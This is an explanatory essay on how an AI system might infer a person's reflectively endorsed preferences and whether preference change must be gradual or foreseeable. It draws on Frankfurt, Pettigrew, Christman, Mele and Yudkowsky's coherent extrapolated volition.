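# Inferring what a person would want on reflection, and whether preferences must change gradually and foreseeably

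## What reflective endorsement means, and two conditions on how preferences change

A person reflectively endorses a preference when she would stand by it after thinking it over, by standards she accepts. Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, use the idea to separate the desires that are properly a person's own from those that merely influence what she does. The idea also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. An AI assistant that buys or recommends things for someone has to work from some idea of what she wants, but people often want things they wish they didn't want, or would stop wanting if they thought about it.

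Many proposals would therefore have a system serve the preferences a person would endorse on reflection. Since she mostly hasn't done that reflecting, the system has to extrapolate, or work out what she would prefer after learning or reflecting more. Reflection can change what people want, so every extrapolation is partly a claim about preference change. It seems natural to ask that the change be gradual, so that the system doesn't suddenly start serving preferences she wouldn't recognize as her own, and anticipable, so that someone could have predicted it. Both "gradual" and "anticipable" have several meanings.

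### Four kinds of preference

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, listed six things that an AI system could align with:

- instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do;
- expressed intentions: it does what she means by the instruction;
- revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers;
- informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed;
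- interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for her;
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. His paper therefore uses reflective endorsement to test principles that a whole society might adopt, which is different from applying it to one person's preferences.

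A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices suggest she prefers. Economists have long worked with such preferences, and machine learning researchers adopted the practice from them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common model, in which the probability that a person makes choice *c* is proportional to exp(β·E[U(*c*)]). U is her utility, a number for how much she wants an outcome, E[U(*c*)] is the utility she can expect from the choice, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. She chooses at random when β = 0, and in the limit of infinite β she always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An algorithm searches for the U that best explains her observed choices.

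Gabriel has practical and philosophical objections to relying on people's choices. Many different utility functions make the same behaviour optimal, so a person's choices alone cannot settle which one is hers. Choices also give little information about situations that people seldom meet, such as emergencies, where getting it right may matter most. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they steeply discount the future. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has had little all her life may want little because she has learned to expect no more. Gabriel's more basic objection is that it is unclear why the mere fact of a choice should have any authority over what a machine ought to do.

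A stated preference is what a person says she prefers when asked. It predicts her later choices slightly less well than her earlier choices do, though one might expect it to be closer to her considered view than a click is. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar cases. An agent working from the earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of each person's choices in 13 new pairs, and an agent working from the written instructions predicted 71%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

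That is a reason not to dismiss choices as evidence. But the experiment measured the agent's success against a set of choices, so an agent that faithfully copies a person's inconsistencies scores well whether or not the person would stand by them. The people who gained most from the choice-based agent were those whose choices most often departed from standard expected-utility theory, and they are the people one would most like to ask whether they stand by the inconsistency after seeing it.

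An informed preference is what a person would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Using informed preferences removes many errors, but as Gabriel notes, the system can no longer work from observation alone, because it has to correct the preferences it observes. These corrections also don't address the person's ultimate goals. On David Hume's view of reason, someone could be fully informed and reason flawlessly and still want anything, including to harm herself or others.

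Reflective endorsement means standing by one's own desires, which is a separate matter from knowing the facts and reasoning well. A gambler can know the odds exactly, reason impeccably from what he wants, and still want to bet, whether or not he stands by that desire. Philosophers often describe this in terms of second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a book about how to decide when one's values may shift, gives a gentler example. Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. He isn't missing any fact about jokes, but he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more, like his friend Gail. A system that served his present preference for serious evenings over frivolous ones, however well informed that preference was, would not account for how he wants to change.

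### Five minutes, thirty minutes or none

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives a simple example. At 1:00 pm, a person who has been working all morning wants to spend five minutes on social media. She knows that once she logs on she will want thirty, and that afterwards she will wish she had stopped at five. The symbol > means "ranks above".

| Time | Her ranking if she logs on | Her ranking if she does not |
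|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | five minutes > none > thirty | five minutes > none > thirty |
| 1:05 pm | thirty minutes > five > none | five minutes > none > thirty |
| 1:31 pm | five minutes > none > thirty | five minutes > none > thirty |

Suppose she logs on and stays, and the service records a thirty-minute session. If the system assumes one fixed ranking behind her behaviour, it will infer that she prefers thirty minutes to five, since she could have left at 1:05, and thirty to none, since she could have stayed away. It will therefore rank thirty minutes first, although she ranks it last both before and after the session. The model with β doesn't help much, because it treats mistakes as random deviations from what she really wants, whereas she overstays every time.

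Suppose instead that she foresees her 1:05 ranking and treats it as fixed. She realizes that if she logs on, she'll stay for thirty minutes, so she settles for not logging on. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice. The records now show no session, and the system may infer that social media doesn't interest her. That inference is also wrong, because she wanted to spend five minutes on it.

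Her choices can show this if she is given the right one to make. Suppose that at 12:59 she could install an app that logs her off after five minutes. If the app is little enough trouble, she will install it, log on, and get nearly what she wanted. A system that saw her install it would learn more about her considered view than it would from a month of sessions, so the mistake is to look only at the choices she makes at 1:05.

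Recommender systems, the programs that decide what to show people online, face this problem on a large scale. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user with a fast, impulsive response and a slower, deliberate one. If the next item appeals to her impulse, she continues whether or not she would prefer, on deliberation, to leave. When a change to the platform raises engagement, she may be better off by her deliberate standard, or impulse may be driving more of her decisions. It is hard to tell which has happened, even with detailed measurements of her behaviour. Even a company that sincerely wanted to please its users would be misled if it assumed that their clicks showed what they wanted.

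The table gives her rankings at different times, but it doesn't show that she would endorse the 1:00 ranking on reflection. She might think it over and decide that half an hour of idleness was fine after a hard morning. Some philosophers hold that the 1:05 desire never came from her "true self". Others treat the person at 1:00 and the person at 1:05 as two selves who owe each other a compromise. Pettigrew suspects that people side with the earlier ranking partly because the change is so brief and reverses itself, a reason that doesn't apply when a change lasts.

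### Gradual and anticipable

"Gradual" can describe how much a preference changes, how long the change takes, or how each stage relates to the one before. A change can easily be gradual in one of these senses but not another. The change Giang hopes for is both small and slow. Pettigrew quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" from left to right that some people make as they age, which is slow but large. A person might approve of every stage of such a change by the standards she held just before it, and still end up with views that her younger self would have found appalling, because approving of each step doesn't guarantee approving of the whole change.

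Mixing up the senses affects design. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on how far and how fast an AI system may shift someone's preferences. At each moment, they measure the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. One limit applies to the sum of these gaps over time, and the other to the gap at each moment. They present the second as a limit on speed, since they worry about sudden changes, but it restricts how far the person's preferences may be from the baseline at any time, not how far they may move from one moment to the next. It would therefore allow a sudden jump right up to the limit and rule out a very slow drift that eventually crossed it.

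To call a change "anticipable", we need to specify who can anticipate it. The person may foresee the change herself, as the woman at her desk does at 1:00 pm. The system may predict it from her history, or from the histories of thousands of people like her, even if she doesn't foresee it. She may also have authorised the change in advance, which takes more than foresight. Giang foresees how an evening with Gail will change him and wants it to happen. The woman at her desk foresees her 1:05 ranking just as clearly, but if she installs the app, she authorises it to stop that ranking from having any effect.

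Pettigrew sorts his everyday examples by speed, duration and cause. Foresight cuts across his headings, and there is a case for each combination:

| | Foreseen by the person | Not foreseen by the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | A recruit joins the police knowing that officers tend to take on the conformist values of the force | Someone drifts across the political spectrum over decades, with no particular cause |
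| **Abrupt** | Someone logs on for five minutes knowing that she will then want thirty | A diagnosis of serious illness changes what someone cares about |

Some cases could fit more than one cell. A student of politics might expect her own drift, and a person with a family history of illness might half expect the diagnosis and its effect on her. Foreseeing that one's values will change also differs from foreseeing what they will change into. This difference matters especially for experiences such as parenthood, because a person may be unable to know beforehand what they are like.

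### What the conditions might be for

A condition on how preferences change could help a system infer what a person would endorse. If preferences change in small steps, last month's are a fair guide to this month's, so a system can track them without forecasting where they will end up. If the change is predictable, the system can work out the later preference before the person has it, even if she didn't foresee the change herself.

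Knowing what someone will later prefer doesn't explain why that preference should count now. In Pettigrew's book, a woman named Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Given her present values, the conservation job would suit her well and police work would frustrate her. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the work will then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation fits her current ones. If an adviser, human or machine, could forecast all this perfectly, should her future preference override her present one? Some might say it should if she had agreed to the change beforehand, or if she would approve each step. Others will say that only the quality of her reasons matters, not how quickly she reached them.

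This is harder because it matters when the person endorses the preference. Pettigrew points out that if endorsing a preference while she has it is enough to make it her own, then the addict counts as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If she must endorse it at some other time, many people changed by a major experience will fail the test, because they would not have approved of their new preferences beforehand. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes the same difficulty for designers of AI when people's moral judgements shift over time. The system could follow the latest judgements, earlier ones, or some combination.

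Finally, the conditions might protect people from manipulation. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the "nudge" (a way of presenting options that steers people without removing any option), proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers are happy about it "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child, though he was firmly against having one. He comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and is glad of it, so the nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test. The flaw, Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, is that people in such cases judge the nudge legitimate only because it led to a change in their values.

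The same worry applies to Kanwal and Tran's test of reflective endorsement, which is whether the person, with the preferences she has at the end, would stand by what happened. They guard against it with the separate limits on influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) offers a different remedy, focused on the process. It recommends that designers heed people's metapreferences (preferences about their own preferences), specifically those about how their preferences form. It treats manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable, and learning and deliberate work on one's own character as acceptable. This distinction doesn't refer to speed or foresight, though slow, announced influence may be easier to notice and refuse.

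So a proposal could need preferences to change in small steps to know what someone would endorse, her advance consent to act on it, and something else to protect her from the system's own influence. Or it could need none of these and depend on a different kind of condition, such as the quality of her reasons. Which of these conditions does extrapolation require, and for which purpose?

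## The unwilling addict: Frankfurt's second-order desires

Much of the later work on endorsing one's own desires goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt argues that persons differ from other creatures with minds in the structure of their wills. Persons want things, but they also want some of their desires, and not others, to move them. He describes this structure at a single moment, without reference to how a person's desires have changed or will change. If he is right, a system could serve endorsed preferences without any condition on how those preferences change.

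### Desires, wills and volitions

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so someone can want something without feeling anything about it, or while sincerely believing that he doesn't want it. Most first-order desires don't lead to action because others are stronger. The desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would move him if he acted, is his will. His will can differ from his intention, because he can firmly intend to work and still give in to a stronger desire to do something else.

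Frankfurt illustrates second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have, with a physician who treats addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't get any if the craving comes.

The physician's wish differs from a second-order volition, which is wanting a certain desire to be one's will. For example, someone has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be what actually moves him. Unlike the physician, who needn't want the drug at all, he must already want to concentrate at least a little.

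Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions make someone a person. He calls a creature without them a wanton. Animals, very young children and perhaps some adults are wantons. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, objects that this use of "person" is a bit stipulative, since an adult without such volitions would presumably still be a person. Frankfurt concedes in a footnote that his usage is somewhat arbitrary.

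He illustrates the distinctions with three drug addicts. All three have the same physiological condition, and all three inevitably take the drug.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. When the craving wins, he can say without absurdity that a force other than his own made him take the drug.
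- The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he has no stake in which of them wins.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

Anyone who saw only how often they took the drug could not tell the three men apart. Their revealed preferences are the same.

### Helping the three addicts

Suppose an AI assistant handles each man's shopping and appointments, and its designers define endorsement as second-order volition. The assistant should then follow the unwilling addict's desire to refrain, even though he acts on the craving every time and may ask for the drug while the craving lasts.

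If the assistant locks the drug away, the addict won't take it, but the craving is still the desire that would move him if he could reach the drug. On Frankfurt's definitions, he has lost some freedom of action and gained no freedom of will, because he still doesn't have the will he wants. Treatment that weakens the craving would come closer to what he wants. A lock that he closes himself while he is calm would too, like the app that logs a person off after five minutes, because at that moment the desire to refrain does move him to act.

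For the willing addict, the assistant should do the opposite: buy him the drug and, if his craving fades, help him bring it back. It can't refuse on the ground that he acts unfreely. Frankfurt holds that the man's will is not free, since the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to, but that he still takes the drug freely, because this is the will he wants. The philosopher Scanlon calls the match between the craving and the second-order volition a coincidence. Frankfurt was writing about freedom and responsibility, and he didn't propose that anyone should supply the drug. But a designer who doesn't want the assistant to supply it needs another standard, such as the man's well-being or how carefully he has thought about his life.

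The wanton addict hasn't endorsed either of his conflicting desires. Calling him neutral would wrongly suggest that he had considered both and found them equally acceptable. The assistant could follow his strongest desire or look after his health, but it couldn't justify either policy by his endorsement. It might try to work out which desire he would back if he began to care, but that would be extrapolation, and Frankfurt gives no method for it. A person whose second-order desires conflict presents a similar problem, because he may have no second-order volition to serve until he resolves the conflict.

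The physician example shows how easily an assistant could misread a metapreference. Either the physician or a lapsed willing addict who misses his craving might say, "I wish I wanted the drug." An assistant that responded by having the drug delivered would please the addict but horrify the physician.

Frankfurt's test requires the assistant to know a person's current second-order volition, but not to predict anything. The assistant can't simply ask, because Frankfurt says people can be as ambivalent and self-deceived about their second-order desires as about their first-order ones. Stuart Armstrong's later models address how a system might learn metapreferences from data.

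A second-order volition can also fall well short of reflective endorsement. Frankfurt allows that a person may form one capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and he sets no essential restriction on what it is based on. Some people are kind when they want to be kind, without forethought. A man who hated his addiction only because an acquaintance had sneered at it would still count as an unwilling addict, though he might not stand by that volition after thinking it over.

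### A smoker who wants different preferences

Decision theorists and economists have worked with a similar idea, using preferences between options instead of single desires. Suppose Lena, a smoker, can spend her break smoking a cigarette, chewing nicotine gum or doing neither. She ranks the cigarette first, the gum second and doing neither last, but she wishes she preferred doing neither to smoking the cigarette.

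The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), followed Frankfurt and treated a preference as something that a person can itself prefer to have or not to have. Using "pref" for "is preferred to", Lena's situation is:

- cigarette pref nothing;
- (nothing pref cigarette) pref (cigarette pref nothing).

These don't contradict each other, because one compares two ways of spending a break and the other compares two states of mind Lena could be in.

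It is less clear where her second-order preference could come from. Suppose she currently values smoking the cigarette at 10 and abstaining at 4, and that a preference matters only through what it leads her to do. Since she prefers the cigarette, she'll smoke and get 10. If she preferred abstaining, she would abstain and get 4. By those values, she should be glad that she prefers the cigarette, so her wish to change must rest on something the numbers don't measure. Perhaps she dislikes having the craving, whether or not she smokes. Or perhaps the numbers measure how strongly she wants each option, not how good she thinks it is.

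In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) criticized his colleagues for assuming that a single preference ordering could reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarize her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices. Lena's ordering describes her choices well enough, but it may be a poor guide to the other three. Sen was particularly interested in commitment, which he contrasted with sympathy. Commitment can lead someone to act on a principle even when doing so reduces her own welfare. To make room for it, *Rational Fools* replaces the single ordering with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of preference orderings.

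Lena's three options can be put in six strict orders. She might most want to have the order nothing, gum, cigarette. Her second choice might be gum, nothing, cigarette, and she might rank her actual order last. An assistant can learn more from this metaranking than from Jeffrey's formula. If she can't yet prefer nothing, preferring gum would already be an improvement by her own standards. A metaranking can therefore describe a gradual change in which she considers each stage better than the last, but she could equally well go straight to the order she ranks first.

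Neither Jeffrey nor Sen gives a procedure for changing the original ranking. Haret and Wallner (2021) give one in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, adapting the AGM theory of belief revision (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson). They start with a ranking of options and a new comparison that must be accepted, and aim to add the comparison while keeping as much of the old ranking as possible.

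Lena's list contains two direct comparisons, cigarette over gum and gum over nothing. The new comparison is nothing over cigarette. Together, the three would form a circle, with each option better than the next and the last better than the first, so she has to give up at least one of the old comparisons. In Haret and Wallner's approach, she ranks the comparisons themselves by how much she wants to keep them. The procedure starts with the new comparison and any old ones that don't conflict with it. It then goes through the remaining old comparisons in order of importance, adding them back unless this would complete a circle. Equally important comparisons are either all added back or all left out.

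| Old comparison that Lena would rather keep | Her revised ranking | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette over gum | Nothing > cigarette > gum | Offer nothing, and prefer a cigarette to gum if she must have something |
| Gum over nothing | Gum > nothing > cigarette | Offer gum |
| Neither more than the other | Nothing > cigarette, with gum unranked | Steer her away from the cigarette, with no guidance about gum |

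So "I wish I preferred nothing to a cigarette" supports three different policies. None of them matches Lena's ideal order, which puts having nothing first, gum second and a cigarette last. To reach that order, she would have to add that she wants gum to rank between the other two.

Haret and Wallner also prove a result in the other direction, that someone whose revisions meet four coherence conditions revises as if she were following a ranking of her comparisons. The result assumes that new information doesn't rule out combinations of old comparisons that the earlier information left open. An assistant might therefore learn about Lena's priorities from what she gives up when she changes her mind. This resembles inferring preferences from choices, except that Lena is choosing between parts of her own ranking.

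The revision is gradual only in the sense that it discards no more than it has to. It can still move Lena's last choice to first place in one step, as the table shows. It does not depend on how long the change takes or whether anyone foresaw it. Haret and Wallner stipulate that the new comparison comes from an authoritative source and overrides the old ranking. The procedure would be the same whether the comparison came from Lena's considered judgement, her doctor or a company with something to sell. They set out to make revision coherent, which leaves open why any source should have this authority.

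### Why should the higher desire win?

The philosopher Gary Watson put that question to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975). He pointed out that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so a person could be as indifferent to which of them prevails as the wanton is to which of his first-order desires does. Watson asked what gives these volitions "any special relation to 'oneself'" (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). If the answer is that the person also wants to have them, the same question arises about that third-order desire, and so on without end.

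Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He wrote that only common sense and fatigue keep people from seeking approval of their desires at ever higher orders, but that stopping need not be arbitrary. When someone commits himself decisively to a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and he has decided that no further question remains. Watson replied that this is just an arbitrary refusal to go any higher.

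Watson preferred to distinguish desiring something from valuing it (thinking it good or worth doing). A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no merit in doing so, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. Valuing and desiring differ in the source of the want, and the same want can have several sources. Someone may want to eat because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating or because she thinks she ought to be well nourished.

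This suggests a better account of the unwilling addict, which is that he thinks taking the drug isn't worth it. He probably isn't comparing his desires and choosing a favourite. This account would also explain Lena's numbers, if 10 and 4 measure the pull of each option and she judges their worth differently. An assistant built on Watson's view would ask her whether smoking was worth it, which is easier to answer than whether she wants to want a cigarette.

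But people's value judgements can be mistaken too. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. This man sees no value at all in acting on them, unlike someone who chooses celibacy but admits that he is giving something up. An assistant that sided with the first man's values would help him suppress his inclinations. Many people would think that his values needed to change, not his inclinations.

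Marilyn Friedman generalized this criticism in *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986). Accounts like Frankfurt's use higher-order attitudes to judge lower-order desires, but people acquire both through upbringing and social pressure. Suppose a woman has learned to believe that her place is in the home and wants to be content there, but she is restless and keeps wanting other work. On a top-down view, she needs to overcome her restlessness. Friedman thinks the restlessness may be the more trustworthy guide, and that each level should be able to correct the other.

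If she is right, a system can't settle a conflict just by finding out which desire is higher-order. It needs some way to distinguish the woman's restlessness from the addict's craving. One possible test, which doesn't depend on a desire's place in a hierarchy, is whether the desire responds to reasons. Her restlessness might fade if her life at home became more interesting, whereas the craving would probably survive anything the addict learned about the drug.

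Frankfurt came to agree that his first answer was inadequate. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, an essay from the 1980s, he called his talk of decisive commitment "terribly obscure", as Peeters reports. He compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone could check her addition forever, but she can stop without being arbitrary if she is confident that more checks would give the same result. Similarly, a person commits herself without reservation when she believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. She is then wholehearted, with no unresolved conflict about where she stands.

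This introduces a kind of prediction into Frankfurt's account, because the person has to expect that she would still hold her view after more thought. She might be wrong, but Frankfurt requires only that she believes it. Anyone who wants to serve her reflectively endorsed preferences will also care whether the belief is true, and finding out requires extrapolating what she would think.

Frankfurt changed his answer again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), this time relying on satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire when she endorses it and is satisfied with that endorsement, meaning she has no tendency to change it. Satisfaction isn't another desire or decision, so it doesn't need a higher-order endorsement, and the regress stops. Friedman's restless woman is not satisfied, so on this account she doesn't identify with the desire, which seems right.

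However, people can lose the tendency to change because they are depressed, exhausted or resigned. If the woman gave up hope of other work, she might stop feeling restless. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that her lack of interest in change come from her understanding of her own state of mind. That rules out numbness, but perhaps not resignation that she is fully aware of. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later attempts solve the regress, but argues that they don't provide sufficient grounds for human personhood.

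### How the desire got there

Wholeheartedness and satisfaction, like second-order volition, concern the state a person is in and not how she got there, as Frankfurt intended. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he supposes that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He concludes that the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same time are each fully responsible for turning it on. He also sees nothing incoherent in the idea that someone else might be responsible for a person's having a free will.

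A hypnotist could implant both a craving and the wish to be moved by it. If the subject wakes up with no reservations about either, he meets Frankfurt's requirements for acting freely. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), Frankfurt said explicitly that how a person came to identify with his motives makes no difference to whether he acts freely.

So Frankfurt doesn't require change to be gradual or foreseen. The hypnotist's subject changes overnight without expecting to. A person doesn't even have to know which desire he is endorsing. Frankfurt mentions a man who admires someone so much that he wants his will to be the same as hers, whatever hers turns out to be.

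Frankfurt's account describes a person's desires at a single moment, so it also can't settle conflicts between desires she has at different times. At 1:05 pm, the woman in Pettigrew's social media example may want to stay online and want to act on that desire. By 1:31 she may reject both desires. Frankfurt can identify which desire she endorses at each time, but not which of the two a system should follow. This is harder to settle when a person's second-order preferences change together with her first-order ones, as they might when she becomes a parent.

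Frankfurt's indifference to how a desire arose has some merit. Nobody chooses the upbringing that first shaped their desires, and if outside influence disqualified a desire, hardly any would be left. He was also mainly concerned with responsibility. One can hold the manipulated addict responsible for taking the drug and still think that whoever addicted him had no right to, and shouldn't be able to cite the addict's contentment as an excuse. A system that can influence the people it serves is in the same position as the person who caused the addiction.

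John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), therefore made the way a desire develops part of the test. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

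Christman's test gives a plausible verdict on Pettigrew's reluctant adoptive father. He would have resisted the government's manipulation if he had noticed it, so his later gladness doesn't legitimize it. The test depends on how a person would have reacted to the process that changed her preferences, not on how fast it was or whether she foresaw where it would lead. She passes if an argument she would happily hear again changes her mind in an afternoon, and fails if her employer shapes her tastes over twenty years by methods she would have rejected.

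Slow change does cause trouble for the test in another way. If a process alters a person's standards gradually, she may no longer object by the time the change is large. Christman's ban on influences that inhibit reflection would rule out some of these cases, but a process could change what someone values without impairing her ability to reflect. His revised view, in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), requires that the person not feel alienated from the desire when she reflects now on how it came about. This avoids guessing how an earlier self would have reacted, but it may let the happy father pass again, because he judges the government's methods by the values they gave him.

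In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele uses two academics to test whether a person's autonomy depends on how she acquired her values. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but more relaxed, until her dean has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her new way of life as fully as Ann does, and the two women are now alike in every respect that matters to Frankfurt. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous with respect to these values, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to control her mental life and left her unable, in practice, to shed them.

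Brainwashers who took ten years to change Beth would have bypassed her capacities just as surely as those who changed her overnight, so the speed of the change isn't the problem. Advance consent can make a difference, though, because Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves. He makes another for people who already had attitudes that would support identifying with the new value. Giang would like to care a little more about frivolity, so he might keep his autonomy even if a hypnotist gave him a taste for jokes while he slept.

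Both historical theories protect people from manipulation better than Frankfurt's does, but they require more information. A system would need a record of how a preference came about, including its own part in it, and on Christman's original test it would also need to estimate how the person would have reacted to seeing that record at the time. An extrapolated preference doesn't have such a history yet, because the person hasn't gone through the learning or reflection that would produce it. The closest equivalent is to ask whether she would resist the imagined process, and the answer depends on what the system imagines her learning, in what order and from whom.

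## Fred and the two boxes: Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) about a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. He proposed that it should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. "Coherent" refers to combining the wishes of billions of people. But Yudkowsky built the idea from cases about one man, Fred, and most of it applies just as well to a system that serves one person.

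Fred wants a diamond. He knows it is in one of two boxes, guesses box A, and asks a friend to hand him box A. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls taking box A Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred nevertheless wants box B. He gives several reasons why simply handing over box A wouldn't help:

- Fred would be disappointed when he opened it.
- He would predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B, whereas he would be satisfied if he had box B.
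- He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and named box A only because of a wrong guess.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

All four favour box B, so a helper could rely on any of them here. They can disagree when a choice changes the person who makes it. In Pettigrew's example, the government pushed a reluctant man into adopting a child, and he was later glad of it. A helper who went by predicted regret would have sided with the government, while one who asked what the man was trying to achieve would have found that he wasn't trying to adopt.

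Knowing Fred's volition also doesn't settle how to act on it. The friend could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, just hand him box B, or let him make the mistake so that he is more careful next time. Yudkowsky also mentions quietly moving the diamond into box A or destroying that box with a flamethrower. Opening the boxes leaves the choice to Fred, while moving the diamond gives him the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, but he never finds out that he was wrong.

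This extrapolation is so short that people don't notice they are making it. Yudkowsky contrasts it with asking how Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, would program a safe and benevolent one. Fred would first need years of education and might have to become smarter. The program he wrote would probably depend heavily on chance events along the way, and today's Fred might not recognize any of the people he could become. Still, some of his present wishes already apply. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

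### Fred's wish to kill Steve

The clause "knew more" in Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolation covers the case of the two boxes. Another clause, "thought faster", covers cases where Fred has the facts but hasn't worked through them. For example, he might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show him how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. In these examples, the two clauses give what Gabriel calls an informed preference. They correct Fred's beliefs and plans, but he still wants the diamond and the banana.

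Second-order desires come in with the next clause, "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding four things:

- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
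- This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after he realized that such beings are a myth.
- He actually wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the rest is rationalization.
- If his hatred diminished, he would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, but Frankfurt's test might not give that result. Fred thinks he is acting out of concern for others, so he may well want his desire to kill Steve to move him to act. He objects to acting from hatred, but he doesn't know that he is doing so. An AI would have to correct his view of his own motives before it could apply the standard he already accepts. Yudkowsky's conclusion also relies on the prediction that Fred's hope of outgrowing hatred would last.

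The same method could turn out badly for Steve. If Fred had hoped to become a harder man who never let pity stop him, an AI might extrapolate a Fred with less pity and find that he endorsed the killing. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation would bring out the better side of human nature, but he says he isn't sure. He adds that he wouldn't murder Steve even if the extrapolated Fred endorsed it, because he doesn't have to help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics.

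Another clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", lets a person decide which of his desires should count. Before working out what Fred's volition favours, the AI checks whether he wants a given desire included. Fred could exclude his hatred. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would exclude his craving, and the willing addict would keep his. This choice is close to a second-order volition, but it concerns which desires shape the extrapolation, not which desire moves him to act.

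The standards for extrapolation have to start with the person as they are now. Yudkowsky points out that we can't ask what definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he were wiser, because the question already assumes a definition. We can ask what definition he would choose if he knew more and thought faster, and then what definition that wiser Fred would choose. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain, which has to begin in the foothills of the current self.

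People also learn from each other. Yudkowsky doesn't want an AI to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell, so he adds the clause "had grown up farther together". A system that serves only Fred would therefore have to predict how other people would influence him and decide which influences to leave out.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can become less reliable or harder to act on. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

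Spread is how unpredictable the result is. There is little spread if Fred will almost certainly want a banana tomorrow, or almost certainly won't, and more if he has a 30% chance of wanting one. The uncertainty may come from quantum randomness, unknown facts or a calculation too hard to carry out.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would complain indignantly about not getting a banana but wouldn't want one once he got it. He would also be muddled about the boxes if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and was still indignant to find box A empty.

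Distance is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how far "firm steps" led to it.

| Distance | The present person's response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | This is his actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | He would readily agree if someone explained it | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | He would need long education and argument, and then find it obvious | Fred does not want to kill Steve |
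| Long | He would find it incomprehensible | A far-future Fred places a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that mean nothing to him now |

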